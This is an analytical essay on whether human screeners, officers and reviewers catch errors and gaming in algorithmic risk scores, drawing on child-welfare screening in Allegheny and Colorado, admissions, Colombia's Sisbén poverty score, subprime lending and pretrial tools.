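After the launch, the county discovered that its live database queries sometimes returned zeros instead of the real figures. A mother with three earlier referrals might appear to have none. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) uses this fault to test whether screeners follow wrong scores. For 11,802 calls in which the screener saw a score and had a choice, it recalculates the score the family should have had and compares it with the one on the screen.

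| Calls | Investigated |
|---|---|
| All calls with a flag on the screen | 66% |
| Calls flagged by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15 on the screen, correct score higher | almost 60% |
| Other calls with 11 to 15 on the screen | about 30% |

Screeners did best when the displayed score was too low. They sent those families for investigation about twice as often as others with similar displayed scores. The investigators, who don't see the score, offered services to more than half of the underscored families they visited, compared with 15 percent of the others. Screeners did less well with mistaken flags, resisting some but still sending more than half of the wrongly flagged families for investigation.

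These results don't show that screeners recognised the wrong scores as wrong. Screeners who never looked at the score would produce the same pattern, because the correct records would lead them to the same families. The screeners did look at it, since the investigation rate for families with a correct removal score of 18 or more rose from 58 to 71 percent when the tool arrived. But they also kept using the records and the caller's account, which limited the damage. They don't seem to have noticed the fault. The tool displayed only a score, so they couldn't see the zeros behind it.

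In a second paper with the same title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) compared families with the same correct score, allowing for the type of allegation, the month and the screener. A mistaken flag roughly doubled the odds of an investigation, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. These investigations had about three quarters lower odds of leading to services or a reopened case. So the screeners acted on some of the tool's mistakes and sent investigators to families who probably didn't need a visit.

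The fault also didn't affect families at random. A false zero can lower a family's score only if the family has a record, so the families scored too low may have differed from the others in ways that a screener would notice on any call.

### Screeners, the tool and race

People might also correct a bias that the tool applies to everyone. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared the screeners' decisions with those the tool would have made by itself. Shortly before the paper appeared, the county warned the researchers that their data contained errors in the numbers identifying each child. They repeated the work with corrected data in Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. These are the corrected shares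 of children investigated:

| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone, investigating every child it rates high-risk | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Tool alone, investigating only flagged children | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 points |

The third row isn't a fair comparison by itself, because that rule would investigate far more children than the screeners did. But the stricter rule in the last row, calculated from the published counts, would investigate only about a quarter of the children and still leave a wider gap than the screeners' decisions did. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that any comparison with the tool alone is purely theoretical, since the county never meant the tool to decide without a person.

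GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a summary by a co-author, describes a screener who dismissed a prison term from ten years earlier as irrelevant to the family's current situation. Such judgments could plausibly narrow the racial gap, because the tool counts old records and Black families may have more of them.

But a narrower gap doesn't necessarily mean more accurate decisions. The tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the screeners in the original data, but 2 points less accurate in the corrected data. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate.

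It also isn't clear that the screeners were the ones reducing bias. Rittenhouse and colleagues, two of whom helped develop the tool, studied 79,725 calls from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, screeners were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a call about a Black child, and the gap was still about 9 to 10 points among children with the same potential for future maltreatment. After the tool arrived, the overall gap shrank by 3.3 points, mostly among the high-risk calls it flagged. This fits the idea that the flag made screeners more consistent. But the study compares the periods before and after the tool, so something else that changed in those years could explain part of the drop.

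### A field experiment in Colorado

Unlike the Allegheny studies, *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomized trial. It covered 4,681 children in a Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met every weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. After someone read out the caller's allegation, a team member looked up the family in a tool much like Allegheny's. The tool showed a score from 1 to 20 for a random half of households and no score for the rest. The score relied mainly on the family's history and didn't use the new allegation.

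To measure harm, the researchers used hospital records that the child-protection agency didn't control. Children whose teams could see the score had 21 percent fewer hospital visits for injuries, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 43 percent to a rise of 2 percent. An index of six kinds of hospital visit, including injuries, fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was only just statistically significant. The researchers had chosen the six measures in advance, but not how to combine them.

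The teams investigated about 30 percent of families whether or not they had the score, and they didn't investigate high-scoring children more often when they had it. Instead, they seem to have chosen better among families with similar scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited when the team had the score, and on 6 percent when it didn't. The teams' notes mentioned custody, siblings and recent changes in the family somewhat more often when they had the score. Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams from having to piece together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what was new.

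They also estimated what would have happened if the county had simply investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the tool, the teams with the score did slightly better, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. The paper's evidence that people using the tool outperform the tool alone is therefore weaker than its evidence that the tool helps people.

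The experiment mostly measured how people handle ordinary errors, but the system was also temporarily unavailable for 11 percent of the children who should have had a score. Those children fared about as well as children whose teams were never meant to see a score. The teams could see that the score was missing, and they still knew how to decide without it. Allegheny's fault was more dangerous because a wrong score looks the same as a correct one.

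### Monitors who don't intervene

The hotline workers had read the case and could have decided it themselves, but many overseers only approve or reject what a system proposes, and they seem to do much worse. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Sele and Chugunova, which found that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. If this holds widely, human review fails in the cases where the public needs it most.

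One likely reason is that monitors start from the algorithm's recommendation when they look for mistakes. If the algorithm rates a family low-risk, a monitor who hasn't formed a view of the case has nothing to compare that rating with. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight* argues that, across government, people can't do the job these policies give them, so the policies make faulty algorithms look safe. It recommends that agencies produce evidence that a form of oversight works before relying on it.

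Lee and colleagues ran an experiment at a selective American university to test whether arbitrary differences between models carry through to admissions officers' decisions. They built two models that predicted admission about equally well, one trained on the previous year's applicants and the other on the previous two years'. The models placed 73 percent of the 19,545 applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each applicant, officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random.

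Applicants on whom the models disagreed got in about 4.4 percent of the time when the officer saw the higher score and 4.0 percent when the officer saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 points could easily be due to chance. Lee and colleagues' conclusion that the officers' decisions were largely unaffected by which score they saw is a little too strong. The upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval is about 1.1 points, and because so few people get in, an effect that large would raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter.

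The officers' independence could also mean that they paid little attention to the score. People who ignore an algorithm don't pass on its mistakes, but they gain nothing when it is right. The experiment used two good models by design, so it can't show what the officers would have done with a broken one.

### Disagreement as an alarm

A judgment recorded before seeing the algorithm's score can reveal a breakdown that nobody suspects. Suppose a hotline takes 1,000 calls a month, and the screener writes down "investigate" or "close" before running the tool. The screener and the tool would each investigate 400 calls. In a normal month they disagree on 240 calls, with 120 that only the screener would investigate and 120 that only the tool would.

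Now a fault wipes the family history from 200 calls, and the tool recommends closing all of them. The screeners would investigate 80 of the 200, so they disagree with the tool on those 80. Over the month, the number of calls that only the screener would investigate rises from 120 to 176. That number typically moves by about 10 a month by chance, so a supervisor watching it would know that something had changed.

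The signal weakens if the county records only what screeners decide after seeing the score. The table shows how many calls only the screener would investigate, depending on how often screeners defer to the score.

| When they disagree, screeners switch to the tool's answer | Normal month | Month with the fault | Increase compared with the usual monthly swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never, because they record their answer first | 120 | 176 | 5.4 times |
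| Half the time | 60 | 88 | 3.7 times |
| Nine times in ten | 12 | 18 | 1.6 times |

In the bottom row, the most obedient screeners have almost silenced the alarm, and the increase could pass for an ordinary bad month.

A county could catch this fault more easily without the screeners, since a simple automatic check would detect the tool's recommendations to investigate falling from 400 to 320. The screeners' answers are more useful for faults that leave the averages unchanged. Suppose an update attaches the wrong family's records to the same 200 calls. The tool still recommends investigating 400 calls a month, so its output looks normal. But on those 200 calls, it agrees with the screener only by chance, and total disagreements rise from 240 to 288, a rise more than three times the usual swing. Such mix-ups are plausible, since the data that the county first gave Cheng and colleagues had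 errors in the children's identification numbers.

A rise in disagreement doesn't show whether the tool or the screeners are wrong, because disagreement would also rise if the county hired inexperienced screeners or if a child's death in the news made everyone more cautious. A rise is a reason to check the tool's inputs and read a sample of the disputed calls, but not to side with the screeners on every call. Even in a bad month, most disagreements are ordinary ones, and on those the tool may well be right more often.

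Recording an answer first would cost Allegheny very little, because its screeners already read the allegation and the records before they run the tool.

### Where the alarm stays silent

Rare faults change the monthly total of disagreements too little for anyone to notice. If the wrong records end up on 10 calls in 1,000, disagreements rise by about two. The screener and the tool will still disagree on about five of those ten calls, but these are mixed in with more than 230 ordinary disagreements, so someone would have to read about 50 disputed calls to find each one. If screeners recorded a number from 1 to 20 instead of a yes or no, a supervisor could read only the calls where that number was very far from the tool's score. In Allegheny, the fault lowered some removal scores by more than 12 points.

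An error that misleads both the person and the tool doesn't cause them to disagree. De-Arteaga and colleagues think Allegheny's screeners coped partly because the fault affected only the tool's copy of the data, and they could still look up the correct history. If the county's own records had listed another man's conviction under the father's name, the screener and the tool would both have counted it against him. Bail hearings have the same weakness. Riley describes a Virginia rule that treats defendants as employed if they work at least 20 hours a week, and an officer who counts informal jobs towards the total. If a stricter officer recorded a defendant who needed those jobs to reach 20 hours as unemployed, the judge and the algorithm would both rely on that answer. An agency that saved staff time by replacing the raw records with the tool's summary would create this problem on every call.

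Catching the algorithm's mistakes also depends on having people who can still do the job without it. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that Allegheny's screeners had learned to decide without a score, and they ask whether people who started later would do as well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions followed the score more closely than those of senior workers who had made decisions before the tool existed. Newer workers may trust the tool more, or they may not have learned to assess a case without it. Judging each case before seeing the score would at least give them practice. But practice teaches little without feedback, and before the tool arrived, Allegheny's screeners never found out what happened to the families they had judged.

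A county that records screeners' answers before showing them the tool's score can test whether disagreements between the two still reveal the tool's errors, without putting any child at risk. It can corrupt some of the inputs from last year's calls, rerun the tool and count how many more disagreements appear. If disagreements rise sharply for screeners trained before the tool was introduced but barely for those trained since, the newer screeners need more training.

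## Does human discretion protect against gaming the score?

The fault in Allegheny County's tool was an accident, but people also distort scores on purpose. When a fixed score decides who gets something, applicants have a reason to change the facts it uses, and they will usually start with the ones that are easiest to change.

Suppose a town gives heating grants to poor households, and 100 of its 200 applicants are poor. Incomes are hard to check, so an inspector looks for visible signs of poverty. The town could give grants to households without a television or to households with a tin roof.

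| Rule | Poor households that get the grant | Better-off households that get it | Correct decisions out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No television, before applicants know the rule | 80 | 20 | 160 |
| No television, after half the owners hide theirs | 90 | 60 | 130 |
| Tin roof | 70 | 30 | 140 |

Television ownership is a better clue to a household's income than its roof until people learn that it affects who gets the grant. Some owners then hide their televisions, and the question becomes a worse clue than the roof, although nobody's income has changed. If every owner hid the television, all 200 households would get the grant and the question would no longer help identify the poorer ones.

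*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites an Indonesian experiment in which a census question about flat-screen televisions led people to under-report owning one by 16 percent on a later survey.

### Applicants who respond to the rule

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) sets out the standard model of this problem. Its example is a school that admits children partly based on the number of books at home, which studies have linked to success at school. Parents who learn of the rule can fill the attic with unread books.

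The model is a game between a Jury, which sets the rule, and a Contestant, who applies. The Jury publishes a rule f that labels each possible applicant 1 (accept) or −1 (reject). The Contestant, whose true facts are x, can present different facts y at a cost c(x, y), and picks the y that maximises

f(y) − c(x, y)

A rejected applicant gains 2 by being accepted, so they change their facts only if a change that gets them accepted costs less than 2. The Jury wants to label applicants correctly by their original facts, and it chooses the rule f knowing how they will respond.

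Suppose the school wants children from homes with at least 100 books, a place is worth $500 to a family, and a book costs $10. If the school sets the cutoff at 100, a family with 51 books will buy 49 more for $490. The school should therefore set the cutoff at 149. A family with 100 books will buy the 49 it needs, while a family with 99 would have to spend $500, as much as the place is worth to it, and so would gain nothing. The school then admits exactly the families it wanted.

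This wastes a lot of money, since families with between 100 and 148 books have to buy books they don't want. It also depends on everyone facing the same cost. If a poorer family lives far from a shop and each book costs it $20 in money and time, it will buy at most 24. Its child won't get in unless the family already has 125 books, even if the child is as promising as others who do. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) finds that making a rule more robust to gaming widens the gap in costs between disadvantaged and advantaged groups.

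Finding the best rule is also harder than the example suggests. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for cases where each state has a fixed price regardless of how the applicant reached it, as with books. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) calls this kind of assumption strong and somewhat unrealistic. For general cost functions, Hardt and colleagues prove that even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable.

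### Colombia's poverty score

In the early 1990s Colombia began scoring households for poverty from 0 (poorest) to 100 under a system called Sisbén. Municipal staff interviewed families at home about topics such as housing, schooling and income, and a computer program calculated a score from the answers. Urban families who scored 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied the records of about 18 million people interviewed between 1994 and 2003.

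Some time after July 1997, the central government gave municipal officials the formula. From 1998, far more people scored just below 47 than just above it, and the gap grew over the following years. A recession in 1999 made many Colombians poorer, but that should have shifted scores generally rather than concentrating them just below 47. National household surveys from 1997 and 2003, in which nobody had anything to gain from a low score, showed no jump at 47.

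Much of the gaming apparently took place in government offices. When Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, most matched, so whoever lowered the scores had mostly done it by changing the answers. In one municipality, staff recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day. The records listed the same supervisor, schooling, earnings and possessions for all of them, and a score of 31. Across the country, about 415,000 people had suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97 percent scored below 47, compared with about half of the people in a 1993 national survey.

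Camacho and Conover think local politicians were buying votes. The jump at 47 was larger where the previous mayoral election had been closer, but only for interviews in the six months before an election. It was somewhat smaller where there were more community organisations or newspaper readers to keep watch, though Camacho and Conover call this evidence only suggestive. They roughly estimate that about three million people had their scores changed, at a cost of about 7 percent of the health and social security budget. They acknowledge that some of those people may really have been poor, in which case the cheating corrected a bad score.

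Giving municipal officials more discretion would hardly have helped. They already ran the interviews, and before they had the formula, when voters still thought an interview was enough to qualify, many officials interviewed unusually large numbers of people around elections. A politician who could declare families poor wouldn't have needed to invent answers. He would also have been harder to catch, because Camacho and Conover found the cheating by looking for a jump at a published cutoff, and there would be no cutoff if mayors decided case by case.

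### When lenders stopped asking questions

American mortgage lending provides better evidence for the value of human judgment. A lender can check a borrower's credit score and compare the size of the loan with the value of the house. A loan officer can also learn things that are hard to document, such as that the borrower may soon lose his job or that the appraiser has inflated the house's value. Economists call this soft information. Collecting it takes time, which is worthwhile if the lender will lose money on a default.

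From about 2000, lenders increasingly sold subprime loans (those to riskier borrowers) to investors, a practice called securitisation. Investors could see only the recorded facts, so lenders gained little by finding out more about a borrower. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) found that credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained 3 percent of the variation in interest rates on subprime loans issued in 1997 and almost 50 percent by 2006. This suggests that lenders had largely stopped using other information.

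Rajan and colleagues then fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000 and used it to predict defaults on later ones. It predicted too few, and the errors grew as securitisation spread. The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores, small deposits or few documents, for whom a loan officer's questions would have mattered most. When the researchers fitted and tested the model entirely within the earlier period, using low-documentation loans, the errors averaged about zero.

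An invented example shows how this can happen without anyone faking a document. Of 100 applicants with the same credit score, 80 have secure jobs and a 5 percent chance of default, and 20 are about to lose their jobs and have a 50 percent chance. An officer who spots the 20 lends only to the other 80, and four of them default. A model fitted to those loans gives that credit score a 5 percent risk. If the lender then stops asking about jobs and lends to everybody, 14 of the 100 default. The model was accurate only because the officer had screened out the riskier applicants before their loans could enter the data.

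Falling house prices also explain part of the failure. But when Rajan and colleagues accounted for falling prices and kept refitting the model to recent loans, about half of the prediction error remained. The model also underpredicted defaults on loans issued from 2001 to 2004, when prices were still rising.

When an agency replaces people with a formula fitted to their past decisions, the formula may become less accurate because it may depend on screening that those people will no longer do. But giving people discretion doesn't ensure that they use it. In 2006, loan officers could still ask borrowers about their jobs, but lenders had lost the incentive to have them do it.

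### Signs that nobody knew to fake

A person can notice things that applicants didn't think to hide. In the heating grant example, suppose an interviewer looks around each kitchen and judges whether the household is poor, without knowing about the television. She is right about 70 of the 100 poor households and 70 of the 100 better-off ones. Her 140 correct decisions are fewer than the television rule's 160 before the gaming, but more than its 130 afterwards.

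Even if she never decides a case, her opinion can expose gaming, just as it can expose a software fault, provided she records it before seeing the rule's answer. If she and the rule err independently, the number of households that the rule would pay and she wouldn't rises from 38 before the gaming to 69 after it. But her judgment stays useful only until applicants work out what impresses her. Some of the signs people rely on are very easy to fake, such as a defendant's expression of remorse.

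Discretion could also deter gaming, since an applicant who can't predict what an official will check takes a risk by lying. Say the grant is worth $200 and hiding a television costs $20 in trouble. If a check catches a fraction q of the people who hide one, and they lose the grant and pay a fine F, hiding is worthwhile when

200 × (1 − q) − F × q > 20

With no fine, the town would have to catch more than 90 percent of the people who hide to make hiding pointless, but with a $500 fine it would have to catch only about 26 percent. So unpredictable checks deter people much more if there is a penalty for being caught.

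A town can get this effect without giving anyone discretion over the grants. It can choose households at random for a thorough inspection and apply the published rule to what the inspector finds. Applicants would know the rule but not whether they will be inspected. Randomising the decisions is worse, because it also turns away honest people by chance and, as Björkegren and colleagues object, people would no longer know how they are evaluated. But random inspections can fail in the same way as Sisbén's interviews if the inspector works for a mayor who wants votes.

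### Staff who work around the score

Some of the American pretrial officers Riley interviewed also adjusted their tool's answers, though they had nothing to sell. One said that when a defendant was close to the line between recommending for and against release, he would "go back and play with it" to see whether changing the employment or drug-use answer made a difference. If it did, he sometimes gave the defendant the better result. He may well have been right about those defendants, but a judge reading the score couldn't know that it already reflected the officer's opinion, and a judge who then showed leniency for the same reason would be counting that reason twice.

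Virginia tells its officers not to override more than 15 percent of the tool's recommendations. Some officers get around the cap by writing their concerns to the court without recording an override. Elsewhere, the head of pretrial services built a rapport with the judges by bringing cake to their meetings, and her staff's written accounts of defendants went into the judges' files. Other officers recommended detention for people accused of rape or child abuse, whatever the tool recommended, because they feared being blamed if something went wrong.

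Kentucky closed off one way of gaming the score by adopting a tool that needs no interview and calculating the scores in state-run call centres. Its officers still write reports that can sway a judge. Riley points out that suppressing discretion also means watching staff more closely, and that their judgment can be useful in cases unlike those in the tool's data. An override with a signed, written reason at least lets a supervisor check whether it was justified. Quietly changing an answer is worse, because nobody can later tell the changed answer from a true one.

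### Secret, changing and robust rules

One alternative to discretion is to keep the formula secret. Colombia did this in 2003, when it introduced a new questionnaire and limited interviews before elections. Camacho and Conover cite later work by others, who found that individuals were manipulating the new system. Hardt and colleagues note that formulas leak and that outsiders can often work them out from the decisions. Secrecy also prevents defendants and benefit claimants from challenging a mistake.

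An agency can also refit its formula as people learn to game it. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this with an example chosen to show how badly it can go. The standard formula's average squared error was 0.27 when nobody manipulated and about 3,960 once people did. Refitting on all the data so far cut the error to 626, then 8.4, then 4.4, but getting close to the best achievable error of 1.94 took about a thousand rounds. When each refit used only the latest round's data, the weights swung back and forth without settling. Colombia interviewed most households only once in ten years, so it could not have run a thousand rounds.

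Björkegren and colleagues design the score to anticipate gaming. In their model, each extra unit of a behaviour raises a person's payment by a weight β, while the cost of each further unit of change rises at a rate α. People therefore change the behaviour by β/α. The designer measures α for each behaviour and chooses the weights that will predict best after everyone has adjusted. This usually means putting less weight on behaviours that are easy to change, even if they predict well at first.

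Researchers tested the idea with 1,557 people in Kenya, using an app that recorded how they used their phones. Lenders there use similar data to decide on loans. In some weeks the app paid people to change one behaviour, such as the number of texts they sent, to measure how hard it was to change. Texts were much easier to change than calls. In a standard formula for guessing income, each text sent cost the user 0.395 cents and each outgoing call earned 0.625 cents. Based on the estimated difficulty of changing each behaviour, a typical user who knew the formula would send about 11 fewer texts a week but make only about one more call. The robust formula cut the charge for each text to 0.107 cents and barely changed the payment for each call.

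In the final stage, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed that they were, for example, high earners. Chance decided which formula each person faced and whether they saw it. These are the typical errors in the payments, pooled over predictions of income, intelligence and phone activity:

| | Formula hidden | Formula shown |
|---|---|---|
| Standard formula | $4.00 | $4.93 |
| Robust formula | $3.80 | $4.31 |

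Showing people the standard formula raised its error by 23 percent. When the robust formula was shown, its error was only 8 percent higher than that of the hidden standard formula. Björkegren and colleagues use this second comparison to measure the loss of accuracy from transparency. The robust formula's error was about 13 percent higher when it was shown than when it was hidden.

The experiment is a mild test of gaming because it ran week by week for small sums, while borrowers and benefit claimants have more at stake and years to learn how to game a formula. The predictions were also poor to begin with. Phone use explained less than 2 percent of the variation in income in the simple formulas, and the typical error was larger than the average payment. The experiment had no group whose payments a person decided, so the results can't show whether a robust formula is harder to game than a loan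 officer.

Human judgment was useful in a different way, for predicting which behaviours are easier to change. The researchers asked 177 people, including academics, research assistants and online workers, to predict how much Kenyans would change each behaviour for money. Their guesses implied that changing behaviour cost people less than it did, but the implied and measured costs had a correlation of 0.75. An agency that can't afford such an experiment could ask its caseworkers which answers people find easy to fake, and give those answers less weight.

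### Facts that can't be changed

Gaming matters much less for scores based on age and past convictions. A defendant can't become older or erase his record before a bail hearing, so a tool like the Public Safety Assessment gives him almost nothing to manipulate. A court that wants to keep judges' discretion over such a tool needs some other reason. The people who process the records still have some influence because they decide which old offences count as violent, and Riley found that practice varied between places. But a clear list of offences would remove most of that influence.

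Using only fixed facts leaves out anything a person could do to improve the score, including things that bring real improvement. Björkegren and colleagues give the example of a student who studies for a test and so knows more. Similarly, a defendant who keeps a steady job to get a better score may become more likely to come to court. The man in the theft case would have needed four years to build up his record at the warehouse, but he could have claimed it in a minute without having it. If the court adds employment to its formula, it should rely on pay records instead of the defendant's word.
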